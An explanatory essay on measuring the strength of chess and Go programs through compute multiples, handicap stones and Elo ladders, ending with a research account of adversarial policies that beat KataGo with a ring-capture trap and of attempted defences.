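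Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies the same idea to improvements in training language models, under the name "compute-equivalent gain".

In chess, people first used such tests to settle an argument about whether programmers or chip makers deserved the credit for stronger engines. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match prompted by two strong players who believed all the progress of the previous ten years had come from faster computers. The new engine Komodo 8, running on a smartphone, played a top engine from 2006 running on a desktop computer that was 50 times faster.

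*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared programs much further apart in age. It matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result gives only a lower bound on the gap in strength. The paper then compared two versions of Stockfish. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match version 13, from 2021. All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less.

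Affordable processors became about eight times faster over the same eight years. Giving version 3 that much extra speed gained it 189 points, half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list. In Stockfish's own tests between versions, the gap was 631 points, so the faster hardware would account for only 30% of it. The estimated share of progress that came from software is therefore 50% or 70%, depending on the rating list. The multiple of 32 has the clear advantage of not relying on a rating list.

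*The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (Kovaci, 2026) gives a larger multiple. Stockfish 18 had 9 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, while Houdini 6 had 100 times as much, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Stockfish still won by 65.5 to 34.5, a lead of about 110 Elo points, so the multiple needed for a tie is above 100. If Houdini 6 still gained around 60 Elo points from each doubling of its time, roughly what Laskos estimated for Houdini 3 at similar speeds, it would need about 350 times Stockfish's time to tie.

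Kovaci's next experiment suggests that time odds still matter, contrary to his conclusion. With the same 100-fold time advantage, Houdini scored 52.5% in 240 games against 20 other modern engines, so time odds of about 100 to 1 make for a roughly even match between Houdini and a typical engine in that group.

### A worked example from KataGo

Go players can combine a compute multiple with handicap stones, which gives an exchange rate between the two. In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Vargo (2020) wanted to estimate how many stones KataGo could give a professional. As a stand-in for the professional, he first used an early Leela Zero network that he thought played at about that level when searching 8,000 positions per move.

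KataGo needed very little search to match this older network. It won about 32% of the games with 16 playouts per move, 48% with 35 and 75% with 50. Vargo therefore used KataGo with 35 playouts as his stand-in and gave it handicap stones against KataGo with far more search.

Vargo first ran the matches with the current version of KataGo. The program's developer, lightvector, then pointed out that Black was not playing as safely as a human with a head start would, and released a test version that did. Vargo repeated the matches with this version as Black.

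| White's search per move | Black's handicap stones | Black's software | White–Black score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 | Original | 24–11 |
| 1,600 | 3 | Updated | 7–28 |
| 8,000 | 5 | Original | 6–4 |
| 8,000 | 5 | Updated | 0–10 |
| 8,000 | 3 | Updated | 4–6 |

The last row is closest to a fair measurement. Three stones roughly made up for the difference between 35 playouts and 8,000, which is a ratio of about 229, or nearly eight doublings (log2(229) ≈ 7.8). A three-stone handicap is worth about two and a half full stones, or 35 points, so each doubling of search was worth about a third of a stone, or 4 to 5 points.

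Ten games are too few for a precise estimate, however. The exact 95% interval for Black's win rate runs from 26% to 88%. If each stone is worth about 215 Elo points, a rough amateur rate, the break-even handicap could be between one and a half stones and almost four. Black also won two games by half a point with the scoring option that compensates White for handicap stones turned off. With it on, White might have won 6–4.

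The factor of 229 is approximate too, because Vargo set White's limit in "visits" and Black's in "playouts". Visits include positions carried over from the search on the previous move, while playouts count only new ones. White therefore searched somewhat fewer than 8,000 new positions on many moves.

The software update raised Black's score with three stones against 1,600 visits from 31% to 80%, a gain of about 375 Elo points with no extra search. If Vargo had stopped after the first day, he would have estimated the break-even handicap against 8,000 visits at five stones or a little more. lightvector warned that such tests probably still overestimated the handicap, because KataGo's method of playing safely was basic.

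Three stones is a reasonable guess for a professional's handicap against KataGo, between Shin Jin-seo's two and the five in the GreenSpot test. But the guess assumes that KataGo at a weak setting makes the same kinds of mistakes as a human.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

A more controlled study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), varied both training and search. It used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and no draws, and a researcher can make it harder by enlarging the board. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure every other player by its distance below that.

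Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions from various stages of training. Each pair of versions for the same board size played 1,024 games, with each version moving first in half of them. A single consumer graphics card could train a model to nearly perfect play on a 9×9 board in about three hours.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the rating of the best model attainable. On every board, these ratings stayed level at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off again at perfect play. While ratings were rising, doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points, and the model with twice the compute won roughly two games in three.

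Jones compares this to a simple lottery. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with a units against an opponent with b units wins with probability

a / (a + b)

This is the Elo formula with a rating of 400 × log10(compute), so the lottery would give 400 points for a tenfold increase. Jones's figure is somewhat higher at 500, and it rose to 600 when he rated all the models by their games against one top model instead of against each other, although those measurements were noisier. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

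Each increase in board size multiplied the minimum training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Formulas fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank quickly as Jones included more board sizes.

The slope is not the same in every game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar rates of improvement in Connect Four and Pentago, but these differed from the rate in Jones's data. The researchers suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks could explain the difference.

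In most of the study, the models searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied this from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board and found that a model with ten times the training could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. A gap that takes 15 times the search to close would therefore take 10 times the training.

These are ratios, and the underlying amounts of computation are very different. A developer trains the program once, but the program searches on every move. Jones was surprised that training and search traded off so simply, and suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

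### Gaps that more computing power cannot close

Jones found that more search helped any one trained model a lot at first and then less and less. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to one of these models and accurately predicted its strength at search sizes left out of the fit. If the curve levels off below the opponent's strength, no practical amount of search will produce a tie, and the compute multiple does not exist.

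Komodo's results show what such a limit could look like in chess. One of the curves fitted to its eight doublings levels off about 860 points above the ten-second version. On that curve, Komodo could never catch an opponent 1,000 points stronger than its ten-second version, however much time it had. But the 860-point figure depends on an arbitrary choice in the fitting, and a version of the curve without a ceiling fitted the data less well but still plausibly.

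Laskos estimated the rating of a perfect chess engine at about 4870 by adding up the rating gains from all future doublings of Houdini 3's computation. Another forum member used Laskos's own rule of thumb and got between 4540 and 4590. The two formulas fit the measured games about equally well, but their estimates of the limit differ by about 300 points.

In the Komodo thread in 2020, Laskos withdrew his general claims about the gain from a doubling and the rating of a perfect engine. He now thought both depended on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. A complete database of perfect moves might rate below some imperfect engines, because it would not set traps for weaker opponents.

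More time can also fail to help a program that is far from perfect. Blass imagines a game that ends after 20 moves, with the winner decided by a calculation that takes 24 hours. An engine with two hours per game would play no better than one with one hour. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small gain from doubling the time doesn't prove that a player is close to perfect.

### Which reference model?

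The same Elo gap can correspond to very different multiples of thinking time. According to rebel13.nl, Fruit 2.1 gains about 120 points when its time doubles from one second per move to two. Stockfish 14 needs 16 times as much time for the same gain. An opponent 120 points ahead is therefore "2 times" stronger with Fruit as the reference model and "16 times" stronger with Stockfish.

The level of play matters for a similar reason. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that programmers design newer engines for much higher levels of play than older ones. A comparison at modern levels therefore credits the newer engine both for better methods and for suiting large computers, and an older engine may never reach those levels. Both can reach the level of Deep Blue in 1997, where *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern methods need about a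 hundredth of the computing power that older ones do. It also notes that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow hardware, so they might show a smaller saving.

A multiple of computing power may vary less with game length than an Elo gap does. Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 11 falls from 395 points to 225 as the games get longer, but Stockfish 11 also gains less from each doubling of computing power. It gained 88 points per doubling in rebel13.nl's fastest match and 54 in the slowest. Dividing each lead by the corresponding gain gives four and a half doublings in the fast games and just over four in the slow ones, or roughly 20 times the computing power in both cases. The calculation mixes results from different computers and opponents, so only a direct match between the two versions, at several speeds, could confirm it.

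Humans make poor reference models because someone who has five hours for a game can't use fifty in the same way, and nobody has measured how much a grandmaster would gain from doubling the time beyond classical limits. Even at 130 points per doubling, a player would need about eight doublings to gain 1,000 points, which would turn a two-hour game into about three weeks of continuous play.

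## Ratings built from games between programs

A program that no human can beat still loses some games to other programs. Testers can therefore line up players from human level to the best engine, each strong enough to win a fair share of games against the next, and add up the rating differences between neighbors. The total can cover gaps far too large to measure in a direct match. But it depends on assumptions that often fail, and in Go it seems to contradict the results of handicap games.

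### Why rating differences add up

The Elo formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a single positive number s for strength. Player A beats player B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of A winning are therefore s_A / s_B. In a chain of three players, the middle one cancels out:

(s_A / s_B) × (s_B / s_C) = s_A / s_C

Under the Elo model, if A is a 2 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite against C. A player's Elo rating is 400 × log10(s) plus a constant, where s is the player's strength and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the rating difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

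Suppose eleven players are ranked in order, and each scores 64% against the player one place below. The odds at each step are 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78, which is a gap of about 100 Elo points. Over ten steps the odds multiply to about 316 to 1, a gap of about 1,000 points, so the bottom player should score about 1 point in every 300 games against the top player.

With 100 games per link, the standard error of each difference is about 36 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the total over ten links is 36 × √10, or about 115 points. A direct match of 1,000 games between the top and bottom players would have a slightly smaller standard error, roughly 100 points, but it would depend on only about three points scored by the weaker player. Five links of 200 points each would reduce the error to about 64 points with the same number of games. The ladder becomes essential for larger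 gaps, because at 2,000 points the weaker player would score only one point in 100,000 games.

Playing more games reduces random error but not bias. If every link in a ten-link chain overstates the rating difference by 20 points, the total is 200 points too high.

Stockfish's release notes show how small biases could build up. They list gains of "up to 46" points for version 17 over version 16 and for version 18 over version 17, which add up to 92 points. Pohl (2026), who runs a well-known engine rating list, puts versions 16 and 18 only 64 points apart. His games are much slower and the official figures are maxima, so both numbers could be right. But adding the best result at each step would overstate the total gain.

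### When the odds do not multiply

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues give an exact condition for Elo to work. For any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. The researchers found a clear violation among three Go programs: an experimental version of AlphaGo using its value network (which judges positions), another using its policy network (which suggests moves), and Zen, an older program.

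| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Rating the value version against Zen through their results against the policy version would put the value version far above Zen, yet Zen won 60% of the games between them. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each player two more numbers to describe such rock-paper-scissors relationships, and the extended ratings gave the right favourite in all three pairings.

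A program's Elo rating rises if testers add many copies of an opponent it beats. For example, extra copies of Zen would raise the policy version's rating and lower the value version's, although neither program had changed.

Even without a cycle, Elo can rate a player above one it usually loses to. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games where A beats B and C narrowly, while B beats C easily. If A wins 55% against each of the others, B wins 95% against C, and every pair plays equally often, A scores 55% overall and B scores 70%. Elo fits ratings to overall scores, so B gets a higher rating than A.

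These failures are common in real data. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including online chess with 185,000 players and online Go with 426,000. For most of the datasets, they estimated ratings from some of the games and predicted the rest. The model assumes that only the difference between two players' ratings affects the odds of winning, but knowing the ratings themselves improved the predictions. They rejected the model for all eight datasets.

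Even so, Elo and similar systems predicted results better than more flexible ones in six of the eight datasets, including chess and Go. Tang and colleagues explain that most players have too few games for a complicated model to learn much about them. This result supports online ratings more than ladders, because online opponents are usually close in strength, and a formula that predicts close games well can still be wrong when extended over 1,000 points. Engines also play thousands of games each, and with that much data the more flexible systems tend to predict better.

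### Cycles and very long ladders

Cycles may matter more at some levels of play than at others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are most common among middling players and become rare near the top and bottom. Plotted with strength as height and the variety of cycles as width, the game looks like a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player first uses the order of moves on one half of the board to encode an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that says who should win, and the other player resigns. Since the table can contain any results, it can make each strategy beat the next and the last beat the first, as in rock-paper-scissors.

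*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) had already used the same trick to build an exponentially long ladder of Go players, in which each player almost always beats the next. These players also write down numbers, which determine who resigns, and all of them are terrible at Go. A long ladder is therefore evidence of skill only if its players are seriously trying to win.

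The proof does not show where cycles occur among realistic players. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by sampling about 1,000 programs for each of nine games, and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. The games were small, though, and Go was played on a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted groups of three strategies that beat each other in a cycle, and found the same shape in human games from two online servers.

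If the pattern holds for strong engines, the top of an engine ladder should have fairly few cycles. The middle, where the ladder has to connect to human players, would be less reliable. The AlphaGo and Zen example came from roughly that region.

### One opponent or many

A program's rating can change a lot depending on its opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess program that adapts its style to written instructions. Its developers first rated their models and several others by their scores against Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. They then fitted one Bradley-Terry rating per player to 64,746 games between many pairs. Their own models gained about 115 points, while some programs that had done well against the limited Stockfish lost points. One dropped from 1784 to 1691, with a stated margin of only 16 points.

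The developers call their margins optimistic because a single rating per player cannot describe every matchup. They trust the ranking more than the gaps between ratings, but a ladder relies on those gaps.

Very unequal matches are also a problem for Elo ratings. Cauwet and colleagues measured the range of strength in several board games in two ways, by adding up the rating differences between neighbouring programs and by converting the strongest program's score against the weakest into a rating difference. The two results should be equal under the Elo model, but they weren't. The researchers conclude that Elo describes large differences badly, and they prefer adding up the smaller ones.

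Occasional crashes distort the measured rating gap much more in a lopsided match than in a close one. If a program crashes and loses in 1% of its games, its score in a direct match can't exceed 99%, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points even if the true lead is 2,000. In a match it would otherwise win 64% to 36%, the same crash rate lowers its measured lead by only about 5 points.

### What a rating of 3900 means

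No rating list for today's best chess engines is solidly connected to human ratings. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines can't be rated realistically on the human scale now that they are superhuman. He tests each new version of Stockfish in 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, with 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move. Each test takes his computer five days. A development version from November 2026 was rated 3920, with a margin of error of 9 points.

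The volunteer group CCRL publishes several rating lists for different time limits and types of chess, and adjusts the time limits of its main lists for the speed of each tester's computer. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Fischer random and 3829 in Chess324, another variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The ratings differ by 264 points, while the stated margins are 9 and 5. Ratings on different lists can differ by more than the margins because each list has its own zero point and the margins cover only random error within one list. The group restarted the Chess324 list from scratch, and Banks advises readers to compare many lists.

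Tying engine ratings to the human scale would require enough games between rated humans and engines. *Giraffe* (2015), a study of a chess program that taught itself, noted that too few officially rated games existed to connect the two scales. It mentioned estimates above 3200 for the best engines of the time, when Magnus Carlsen was rated 2853. The Computer Chess Index now runs engines as bots on Lichess to link its ratings to the site's, but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

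Programs of roughly human strength can get a believable rating by playing humans, but ratings above that level have to come from games between programs. If a tester anchors one engine at 2800 and uses engine-only games to rate stronger engines up to 3800, a 20% error in the rating gaps between engines would shift the top rating by 200 points, and games against humans could not expose the error.

Engine championships only rank the entrants, so they do not solve this problem. By the release of version 17 in 2024, Stockfish had finished first in the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row. Yet the top eight engines on CCRL's Fischer random list are within 33 rating points of each other, with Stockfish 18 second.

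### Unbalanced openings as a handicap

In the forum thread *Mystery engine at CCC* (2023), Kaufman counted that Komodo Dragon 3.2 drew about 96% of its games from fairly balanced openings against seven engines rated above 3500. To get more decisive games, testers now usually start from openings that favour White, and the engines play each opening twice with colours swapped.

Such an opening handicaps each engine in turn. It moves the game close to the border between a draw and a win, where one small mistake can change the result, whereas a handicap between humans makes up for a difference in strength.

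Pohl collects unbalanced openings from human games. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (August 2021), he announced that Stockfish's developers would use them to test every change to the program. He expected the draw rate to fall from about 90% to about 50%. In *COMPLETED*, Modern Times repeated a 14-engine tournament, this time with unbalanced openings, and draws fell from about 93% to 58%. White won 303 of the 728 games and Black won one.

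*Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, shows how much the choice of openings affects a rating gap. Stockfish 17 played 35,840 pairs of games against Stockfish 14 from each type of opening, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

| | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Elo lead of Stockfish 17 | 72 | 164 |
| Pairs that ended level | 62% | 15% |
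| Pairs won for each pair lost | 103 | 156 |
| Lead on a scale based on pairs | 205 | 221 |

The last row uses a formula that ignores level pairs and compares only the pairs that one engine won. With a_k as the number of pairs in which Stockfish 17 scored k points, it is

100 × log10((2a_2 + a_1.5) / (2a_0 + a_0.5))

The two results differ by 16 points on this scale, whereas the Elo lead more than doubles when the openings change. The time handicap that makes the two engines equal, about 16 to 1 at this speed, also does not depend on the definition of Elo.

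Unbalanced openings also limit how large a rating gap the games can show. In 39,000 games on Pohl's list, White won 36.5% and Black won 41 games, or 0.1%. If Black can never win, the stronger engine can at best win as White and draw as Black, which gives it 75% of the points, equivalent to a lead of 191 Elo. Stockfish 17 scored 72% against Stockfish 14, so even a much stronger engine could hardly have beaten Stockfish 14 by more without winning games as Black.

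The advantage can also be too large. If White wins both games of a pair, the pair is tied, as it would be after two draws. Pohl therefore recommends openings with a smaller advantage when fewer than 45% of games are drawn. Kappe reported in *UHO Draw Death?* (September 2022) that some championship games were effectively over two or three moves after the opening, and expected the usable range of openings to keep shrinking.

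Another concern was that Stockfish would become too specialised in sharp positions, since developers keep the changes that win test games, and testing on sharp positions favours changes that help there. In a passage that appears in *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, Stockfish's maintainer calls the switch a success but mentions one case where the measured gain differed considerably between the two types of opening.

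### How much stronger could a chess engine become?

If perfect play has a finite rating, every ladder must end there. Nobody has solved chess, so estimates of its ceiling come from extrapolation.

The forum estimates of a perfect player's rating, based on the gains from more thinking time, range from about 4540 to 4870. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a different method. He related human players' ratings to the average size of their mistakes, and in 2011 extended the line to a player who made none, which gave about 3600. Some engines on today's lists are already rated above 3600, but only because those lists use a different scale.

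Draw rates also suggest a rough ceiling on ratings. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a perfect player would never lose from the normal starting position and could win only when the engine made a losing mistake. If the engine made such a mistake in 20% of games, the perfect player would score 60%, a lead of about 70 Elo. If it made one in half of its games, the lead would be 191. An engine that draws 96% of its games with its rivals may therefore be less than 200 points from the ceiling, at least in games from fair positions.

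That estimate could be too low, because engines with similar weaknesses can draw with each other while a perfect player would beat them both. It also applies only to direct matches from those openings. On Pohl's scale, a perfect player that faced Stockfish 19 and never won as Black could rate at most 3905 + 191, or about 4100.

There is direct evidence that engines are close to perfect in simple endgames. Databases list the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces. According to *Useful data*, access to these databases added 14 to 17 Elo to Stockfish versions 6 to 11 in fast games, but less than 3 to version 15. Positions with more pieces leave more room for mistakes, and Stockfish still improves there. Pohl measured a gain of 15 points in the 10 or 11 weeks after the release of Stockfish 19.

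### Four versions of AlphaGo

The best-known rating ladder in Go comes from DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which compared four versions of the program.

| Version | Results against humans | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015 | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against professionals in fast online games, 2016–17 | 4858 |
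| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5185 |

Zero also beat Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 in slower games. The score against Master implies a lead of about 360 points, close to the 327 in the table. The score against Lee is a weak test of the ladder's 1,446-point lead, because 100 straight wins are compatible with any lead above about 600 points.

The link to humans was much weaker than the links between versions. DeepMind included the ten games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because, according to the paper, games between versions alone would have made the ratings unrealistically high. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol implies a lead of 240 points, but the exact 95% interval runs from 160 points behind to more than 900 ahead.

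In May 2017, when Master played Ke Jie, DeepMind said Master was about three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Many Go players took this to mean that Master could give a top professional three stones. DeepMind then explained that the figure applied only to games between the two programs. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, so each new version became especially good at exploiting the weaknesses of earlier ones. Humans do not necessarily share those weaknesses.

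### KataGo's rating and Shin's two stones

By this ladder, Shin Jin-seo should have had no chance against KataGo in July 2026. AlphaGo Zero is not public, but KataGo is probably stronger after years of further training. If KataGo is only as strong as Zero, and Shin is as strong as AlphaGo Lee, which was about 240 points above Lee Sedol in 2016, then KataGo would be 1,446 points ahead of Shin.

Two stones (two steps from an even game) are worth about 430 Elo points at the amateur rate of about 215 per handicap step. That leaves KataGo about 1,000 points ahead, so Shin would win roughly one game in 350. His chance of winning at least two out of three would be about 1 in 40,000, but he won two, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong. The main explanations lead to different predictions.

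| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The ladder overstates the program's lead over humans | Top professionals would win perhaps one even game in 20 or 100 against KataGo, not one in several thousand |
| A stone is worth much more Elo at the top | Shin would lose practically every even game but win nearly every game with four stones |
| Humans have improved greatly since 2016 | Shin would beat AlphaGo Lee in even games, and the professionals of 2016 would need more stones than he does |
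| The match conditions favoured Shin | He would need more stones with less time, or with KataGo's handicap setting on |

The first explanation is certainly partly right, since DeepMind itself warned about ratings from self-play, but it can't account for everything. Master won 63 games in a row against top humans, 60 online and three against Ke Jie, which puts its lead at about 525 points or more with 95% confidence. At the amateur rate, that is more than two stones, and KataGo is probably stronger than Master.

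There is good evidence that stones are worth more Elo among stronger players. Cauwet and colleagues report, from European Go ratings, how many ranks stronger a player must be to win 75% of even games. Ranks rise from 20 kyu to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, and a 75% score represents a difference of 191 Elo points, so dividing 191 by the number of ranks gives roughly how much Elo one stone is worth.

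| Players | Ranks apart for a 75% win rate | Elo points per rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 6 kyu | 4 | 48 |
| 5 to 3 kyu | 3 | 64 |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 2 | 95 |
| 4 to 6 dan | 1 | 191 |

The table covers only amateurs, and a rank at the top is worth four times as much Elo as a rank at the bottom. The AlphaGo figures fit this trend. Master was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee and reportedly three stones stronger. Since a three-stone handicap is worth two and a half full stones, that is about 450 points per stone. The Elo gap and the handicap compare the same two programs, so if Master was especially good at beating older versions, both would be affected.

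The reason is probably that strong players' results are less random. Suppose the final margin of a game has a standard deviation of 18 points. A player who is one stone (14 points) better then wins about 78% of even games, a lead of about 220 Elo, which is close to the rate among amateurs on KGS. If more accurate play cuts the standard deviation to 6 points, a player with the same 14-point advantage wins 99% of games, a lead of 800 Elo.

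Under the second assumption, a lead of 1,446 Elo corresponds to an average margin of about 21 points, compared with 63 under the first. Shin's two stones gave him a head start of 18.5 points, so he would have won about a third of his games. He would have won at least two games out of three about 27% of the time. I chose 6 points only for illustration, and the calculation relies on the far tail of a normal curve. Still, a large Elo gap is clearly compatible with a small handicap.

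It is harder to say how much humans have improved. If all professionals have improved equally by studying with programs, their ratings against each other would not change. The calculation above already puts Shin 240 points above Lee Sedol's strength, and human improvement alone would explain Shin's result only if he were several hundred points stronger still.

The match conditions probably mattered too, since professionals with much less time than Shin needed about five stones against GreenSpot. But Shin's better conditions would have to be worth about 1,000 Elo to explain the result alone. The rising value of a stone seems to be the largest factor, because the same pattern appears in human ratings, which don't involve self-play.

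Games without a handicap would be the most direct test. In 200 such games against KataGo, top professionals should win about 10 if the true gap is 500 Elo, and probably none if it is 1,446.

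## Opponents who look for weaknesses

The handicaps and ratings described so far come from games in which both sides tried to play well. An opponent can instead look for one mistake that a program makes reliably and build every game around it. In Go, a program that plays like a novice won 97% of its games against KataGo this way.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller network, the attacker, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it did not simply imitate KataGo. In its search, it used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it played stronger versions, and then KataGo with more search.

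The first attacker exploited a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker also passed and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

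The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it found a mistake in KataGo's ordinary play.

### The ring

A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker's trap works like this:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo can easily surround it.
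2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as even an amateur would. But KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

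| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker searched only 600 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had a last chance to win and let it search a billion positions from each, but it chose a losing move every time.

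In a discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested an explanation for why the network misjudges ring-shaped groups, with a little over 70% confidence. The network may judge whether a group is safe by passing counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, it could count the same points more than once. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays itself, so it had few examples to learn from.

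The attacker is very weak against other opponents. It played over 2,300 games on the server KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its search assumed that these human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that a better model of them would have helped much.

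### Giving the program nine stones

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the research team, learned the trap by studying the attacker's games, then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists 14 wins for Pelrine in 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on KGS. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

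Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. The record of the nine-stone game is public. Nine stones give the bot a head start of about eight and a half full stones, or nearly 120 points. A professional with that lead would practically never lose. Wang and colleagues do not give a win rate for these games, so we know that a human can win them but not how often.

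These handicaps make no sense as measurements of general strength. Shin Jin-seo, whose win did not use this weakness, needed a handicap of about two stones for an even match with KataGo. If handicaps added up across opponents, Pelrine would be about eleven stones stronger than the best human player.

### Average results and the worst case

A performance rating is misleading in the same way. Winning 97.3% of the games puts the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), rates KataGo at about 5,120 when it searches 4,096 positions per move, on a scale where the highest human rating ever was 3,877. The attacker would then be more than 1,800 points stronger than any human. Even if that scale overstates KataGo's lead over humans, no plausible correction would make this figure credible.

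Ratings and break-even handicaps estimate average results against a particular set of opponents, so an opponent that a program rarely plays but almost always loses to has little effect on them. Suppose KataGo scores 75% against a group of strong programs, a lead of 191 Elo points. If 1% of its games are now against the attacker and KataGo wins 3% of those, its overall score falls to 74.3% and its measured lead drops by only 7 points.

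A program's worst-case strength is its result against whichever opponent does best against it. Researchers call the gap between that result and the result of perfect play "exploitability". An attacker's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist, so a failed attack does not show that a program is safe.

A perfect opponent might not find the same mistakes as the attacker. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) matched KataGo against a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. Starting from positions in which perfect play wins, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games in one set and in all games in another. On 22 harder puzzles, a strong network that searched 100 positions found a correct move 74% of the time, and searching much deeper eventually made its results worse.

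In the original puzzles, perfect play wins by only half a point, so even a tiny error loses. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Such errors fit the estimate that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play. The mistake with the ring is different because it can turn a huge lead into a loss, so a player can be close to perfect on average and still lose to a novice.

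### Do such weaknesses get trained away?

One could argue that a weakness like this is a gap in the training data, which developers will fill once they know about it, and is little evidence of how well the program plays Go. Developers have fixed some weaknesses this way. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the "flying knife", the corner sequence Shin later used in his second game, until its developers added positions from it to the training.

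Tseng and colleagues trained a new program without those positions, and the same weakness came back. The professional Ryan Li played the flying knife against it and won. In the next game Li agreed to avoid the sequence, and the program won.

The ring weakness has been much harder to fix. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

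Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training new attackers against the defended network:

- **Adding ring positions to the training.** This was KataGo's own defence, and they attacked its networks from December 2023 and May 2024.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. Then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. They repeated this for nine rounds.
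- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's networks were convolutional, which means that they mostly combine information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a program with a transformer instead, a design that can directly relate distant parts of the board.

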